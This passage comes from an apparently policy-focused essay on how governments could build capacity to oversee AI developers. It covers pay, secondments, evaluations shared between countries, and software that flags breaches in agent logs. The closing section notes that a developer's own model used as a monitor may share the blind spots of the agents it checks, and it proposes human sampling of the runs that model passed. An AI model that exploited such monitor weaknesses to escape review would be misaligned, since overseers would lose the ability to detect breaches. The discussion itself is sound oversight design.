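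Small developers might suffer in such a market. A large company can spread the fixed cost of an evaluation over billions in sales and, as a private regulator's biggest customer, can help shape the regulator's methods. Legislators could exempt small firms, as New York and Illinois do, or base fees on revenue.

### Better pay and borrowed specialists

Governments can also try to hire the experts directly. They can pay more than ordinary pay scales allow, as the British institute does with its technical allowance. Whether the higher pay is worthwhile depends on the work. Suppose £145,000 buys either one specialist who reviews ten models a year and spots 80% of breaches, or two generalists who review 20 models between them and spot 10%. If each model contains one breach, the specialist finds eight and the generalists find two. The generalists would be better value for checking whether 20 companies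 had filed a form.

Bank regulators already have some freedom over pay, with mixed results. Congress lets the FDIC set salaries outside the ordinary federal scale, yet the agency still struggled to staff its team for Signature Bank. A fixed allowance also becomes less competitive during a boom, when companies raise their offers. Critics can also argue that very high salaries for a few engineers are hard to defend to other public servants, and that the money might be better spent on retaining experienced staff.

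Secondments, in which an expert works for the regulator temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere, bring in expertise faster than recruitment. The best precedent is from 1986, when other districts lent staff to the thrift regulator in Dallas. The extra staff may have helped curb risky lending there. All the borrowed staff came from the public sector. An AI regulator could borrow people from intelligence agencies, national laboratories or universities when a major model needed review.

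Taking an expert on secondment from a developer is riskier than hiring a former employee, because the secondee will return to the industry and the former employee may not. A regulator could use secondees to train its staff or explain how a developer organises its tests, while keeping them out of decisions about their employer and its rivals. It would also have to be careful with confidential information, because secondees take what they learn back to a regulated firm.

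### Tests that several countries share

No institute has specialists for every kind of risk, but a group of institutes might. In the earlier example, a regulator whose specialists spotted 80% of breaches in one of four areas had an overall d of only 27.5%. If four countries each specialised in a different area and accepted one another's results, each would have a d of 80% without hiring anyone new. Developers would also take each test once instead of four times.

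The British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Such exercises let teams compare their methods on the same model, and differing results can reveal a weak test.

The gain disappears if one partner withholds its results or can't get access to a model. Europe's cybersecurity agency, for example, went months without access to Mythos. A country that had given up its cyber specialists to rely on such a partner would be left with generalists. Each country therefore has a reason to keep some expertise in every area, even though this reduces the saving.

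Sharing secrets among more institutes also makes a leak more likely. If each of four institutes has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. Institutes can reduce this risk by sharing results and test methods but not the model. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, even the test questions may be too sensitive to share.

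The EU's AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk and the British institute can't, so a British finding would have more effect if the office could use it as evidence. That would require an agreement on confidentiality, and it might make developers less willing to give the British institute voluntary access. Developers now cooperate partly because the institute can't punish them.

### Software that reads the records

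The records of AI agents are too long for people to read, so supervisors will need software to choose what to review. Suppose a developer has records of a million agent runs, 100 of which contain a breach. A tool that flags 90% of the breaches and 1% of the harmless runs would produce about 10,090 alerts, 90 of them real. At ten minutes each, one official could check them all in 42 working weeks. Checking the same number of randomly chosen runs would find about one breach.

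Even with a tool this good, 99 in 100 alerts are false, so an office that buys the software still needs its specialists to recognise the real ones.

Financial authorities have used such tools for some time. The ECB's bank supervisors use Athena to search and classify documents, and Heimdall to read the questionnaires banks submit about new directors. Both save time on routine reading, but they are weaker evidence that software finds hidden breaches, because reading a bank's submissions faster doesn't reveal what the bank left out. The study of American workplace inspections is more encouraging because it used machine learning to choose which sites to inspect, although only in a simulation.

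All these tools need data in a consistent form. The bias in German banks' risk models could be detected because a central register held comparable records on every large loan. AI developers keep their logs in different formats and decide for themselves what to record. A rule that set a common format and a minimum storage period would therefore help a supervisor more than a more advanced tool would. The rule would impose costs on developers, which could be heavy for a small company, and a store of detailed logs would attract hackers. Leaving the logs with the developer and letting officials run their software on the developer's systems would reduce that risk.

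A supervisor may also have to rely on a frontier developer's own model to read the developer's records. That model could share the blind spots of the agents it is checking, particularly if both came from the same training. Using another company's model would help, and so would having people read a random sample of runs in full, including runs the checking model had passed as harmless. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen runs that the model had passed and found no breach, they could be 95% confident that it was missing fewer than about one breach in every thousand runs it passed, but a million such runs could still contain almost a thousand breaches.
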